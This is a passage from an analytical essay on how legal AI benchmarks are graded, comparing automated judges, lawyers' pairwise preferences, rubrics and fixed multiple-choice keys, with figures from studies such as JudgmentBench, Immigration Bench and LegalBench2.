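The main check of the automated marking left out each of the three experts in turn. For each of the 50 answers, it compared the left-out expert's mark and the automated mark with the average of the other two experts' marks. The automated mark was closer to that average than the left-out expert's mark for 36, 34 and 37 answers, depending on which expert was left out.

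The automated marks predicted lawyers' marks better than another lawyer's marks did. This is easier than it sounds, because the lawyers differed so much. Fan and colleagues tried a dummy grader that gave every answer 3 out of 10, and it did as well as the left-out expert in about half of the comparisons. The automated graders did so in about 71%, but the team chose this combination after trying several on the same 50 answers, so it might do slightly worse on new ones. The experts marked how well each answer matched the professor's solution, so their marks don't show whether the solution itself was right.

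The choice of grader affects the results even among graders that pass this test. GPT-4o, which passed on its own, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.2 points and GPT-5 78.1. The three graders together reversed that order, giving Gemini 67.4 and GPT-5 70.2.

### Better or worse, not right or wrong

Neel Guha, the first author of the original LegalBench, raises a more basic objection in *LegalBench2*, an abstract from September 2026. Guha argues that most legal AI tests treat answers as either correct or incorrect and assume that experts agree on which is which. In much legal work, some answers are better than others, and experts may reasonably disagree about which is better. The abstract names LegalBench and LEXam as examples of the older approach. It also includes question-specific rubrics, which list the points a good answer should contain, so the objection would still apply if a checklist replaced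 multiple choice.

The LegalBench V2 project page gives the example of two summaries of a court opinion, written for a litigator, that both state the holding. The first gives the holding after two paragraphs of procedural history and leaves out the limits that the court placed on its reasoning. The second opens with the holding and notes which fact limits its use in later cases. Both writers would get the same mark on a multiple-choice question about the holding, but a litigator would want the second summary.

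LegalBench2 will instead use answers that several lawyers have ranked by comparing them in pairs. The abstract reports no results, but two other projects show what such comparisons can measure.

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen US contracts professors wrote short answers to 40 questions of the kind that students bring to office hours. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons between a colleague's answer and one from Gemini 2.5 Pro or NotebookLM, a Google tool that had access to the casebook, each time choosing the answer they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI answer 75.3% of the time, and every professor preferred AI answers overall. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as likely to harm a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of professors' answers.

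The professors' choices are evidence about whether experts find an explanation useful, which LEXam's multiple-choice items can't measure. But they don't show how often the AI answers were legally correct, because the professors were choosing the better of two answers and both could be wrong. A question with a checked answer key tests correctness more directly.

The professors agreed with one another most on policy questions, which have no single right answer. When two professors compared the same pair of answers, they chose the same one about 77% of the time on policy questions and about 65% of the time on hypothetical cases. If two professors each preferred Gemini's answers 76% of the time and otherwise chose independently, they would agree about 63% of the time. By this rough calculation, much of their agreement on hypothetical cases comes from a general preference for the AI answers. Salinas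 and colleagues made the comparison question by question and see stronger evidence of a shared professional standard.

Length may explain part of the preference for AI answers. Of the textual features that Salinas and colleagues measured, only length was associated with a significantly higher chance of winning. The AI answers still won more often than length and style together predicted, so the content probably mattered too.

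*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind CrossLex, tested the effect of length more directly, using practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 tasks from commercial practice, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. When lawyers compared two answers of different levels, they preferred the higher-level one 66.9% of the time. The higher-level answers also tended to be longer. The team then regenerated some of the lower-level answers to make them the longer ones, and estimated that about two thirds of the amount by which the lawyers' preference rate exceeded chance was associated with length. Without that part, the rate would be about 56%. Some of the extra length may be real quality, though, such as an exception that the shorter answer left out.

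So open formats have a version of the longest-option problem. It's harder to fix there, because an editor can make four options equally long but can't tell how long a good memo should be.

### What rubrics show

Grading with a rubric falls between grading against a fixed answer key and grading by preference. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, as updated on 28 October 2026, has 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law, each with its own rubric. The top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5.1, met 75.4% of a question's rubric items on average, but it met every item on only 26.3% of questions.

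The same model scored 88.5% on LegalBench. These three figures measure different things, so the lower ones don't show that the model is worse at immigration law. The 26.3% depends on how long the rubrics are. A model that independently meets each item 75.4% of the time would meet every item on about a quarter of questions with five items, and on about 6% of questions with ten.

The rubrics show differences that a single accuracy figure would not. Every model was better at explaining general rules than at applying them to the person asking. Models met 64.0% of the rubric items on established law but only 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. Even with web search, the best model met 43.1% of the items on recent rules. Multiple-choice questions could also test recent rules if their writers dated them, but the questions would have to supply the relevant facts.

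PLawBench uses rubrics to test whether a model can find the relevant facts. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a client claims to have been scammed, but the offence is illegal fundraising, not fraud. Clients also leave out facts that hurt their case, so the model has to ask about them, whereas a sound multiple-choice stem already contains every fact needed to answer the question.

However, marks depend heavily on the rubric. Shi and colleagues show two evaluations of one answer, about a couple who divorced on paper, went on living together and won a lottery prize. A grader without a detailed rubric gave the answer 76.5 points out of 80. A grader with one gave it 49, partly because the answer didn't cite an article on dividing joint property. Shi and colleagues present this as an advantage of detailed rubrics, and it may be, but it also means that whoever writes the rubric can change a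 score by a third.

Rubrics don't always separate good answers from weaker ones either. In the JudgmentBench study, lawyers also used rubrics written by legal experts to mark answers that a model had been instructed to write at different levels of quality. The answer from the higher level scored better only 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half. About three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties. The levels were based on the instructions rather than an independent measure of quality, so the rubrics may have been measuring something that the instructions didn't change.

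### The case for fixed keys

The best reply to Guha is that fixed answer keys make scoring cheap, repeatable and open to audit. A program can mark 5,000 answers in seconds and give the same marks every time. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time for JudgmentBench at about $48,500, or about $16 for each of its 3,069 judgments. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes for each preference and 4.7 minutes for each rubric score. Testing a new model this way means paying for new judgments or relying on an automated judge.

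Automated judges seem to work well in some settings and poorly in others. In the Stanford study, Llama 4 Maverick matched the majority of professors about as well as the most typical professor did. In JudgmentBench, the ranking of the three quality levels based on GPT-5.4's preferences had an average correlation of only 0.375 with the lawyers' ranking. Anyone who wants to replace lawyers with an automated judge has to check it against lawyers on the same kind of task.

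Fixed answer keys are also easier to challenge than preferences. A lawyer who thinks B is the right answer to the chair item can read section 2-205 and the official comment and argue about one sentence. That may not be possible when 17 lawyers prefer one memo and 12 prefer another. Yang and colleagues, whose results favour preferences, acknowledge that preferences are harder to audit once combined into a ranking.

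Disagreement among lawyers is a drawback of the open formats as well as a reason for using them. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be the reasonable kind that Guha wants to measure, and some may come from haste or from the lawyers usually seeing different versions of the answers. Nobody can separate these causes using the votes alone.

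A multiple-choice test can be cheap and repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, so these advantages don't refute Guha. They do suggest using fixed answer keys for questions with one defensible answer and saving lawyers' time for tasks where no key is possible.

### Which claims need other evidence?

| Claim about a model | Is a well-made multiple-choice score enough? | Other evidence that would help |
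|---|---|---|
| It knows settled rules in a field | Yes, for the jurisdiction and date that the items cover | The same questions without options |
| It can apply a settled rule to stated facts | Mostly | Pairs of items in which one changed fact changes the answer |
| It can research the law | No | Tasks in which it must find and cite the governing authority |
| It can draft a contract or a brief | No | Blind comparisons by lawyers, with a check for legal errors |
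| It can advise a client | No | Conversations in which the client leaves out facts, and questions on unsettled law |

The first two claims are useful. A model that doesn't know the three-month limit will sometimes give a buyer bad advice, however well it writes. The second claim rightly says "mostly" because a model can pick the right option for a wrong reason, and often does so without citing the governing provision. A tester could check this by having lawyers read the model's written reasons for a random sample of, say, 200 items.

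The main obstacle to testing legal research with multiple-choice questions is that the options list the possible conclusions, which a lawyer with a new case has to find. Testing drafting has a similar problem, because recognising a good clause among four is easier than writing one.

Giving legal advice is probably the legal task least like answering multiple-choice questions, and even an open-ended test can miss part of it. On Immigration Bench, models that asked the user more questions earned more credit for fact-finding, but their legal guidance was no better. A test of advice therefore needs to score fact-finding and guidance separately.
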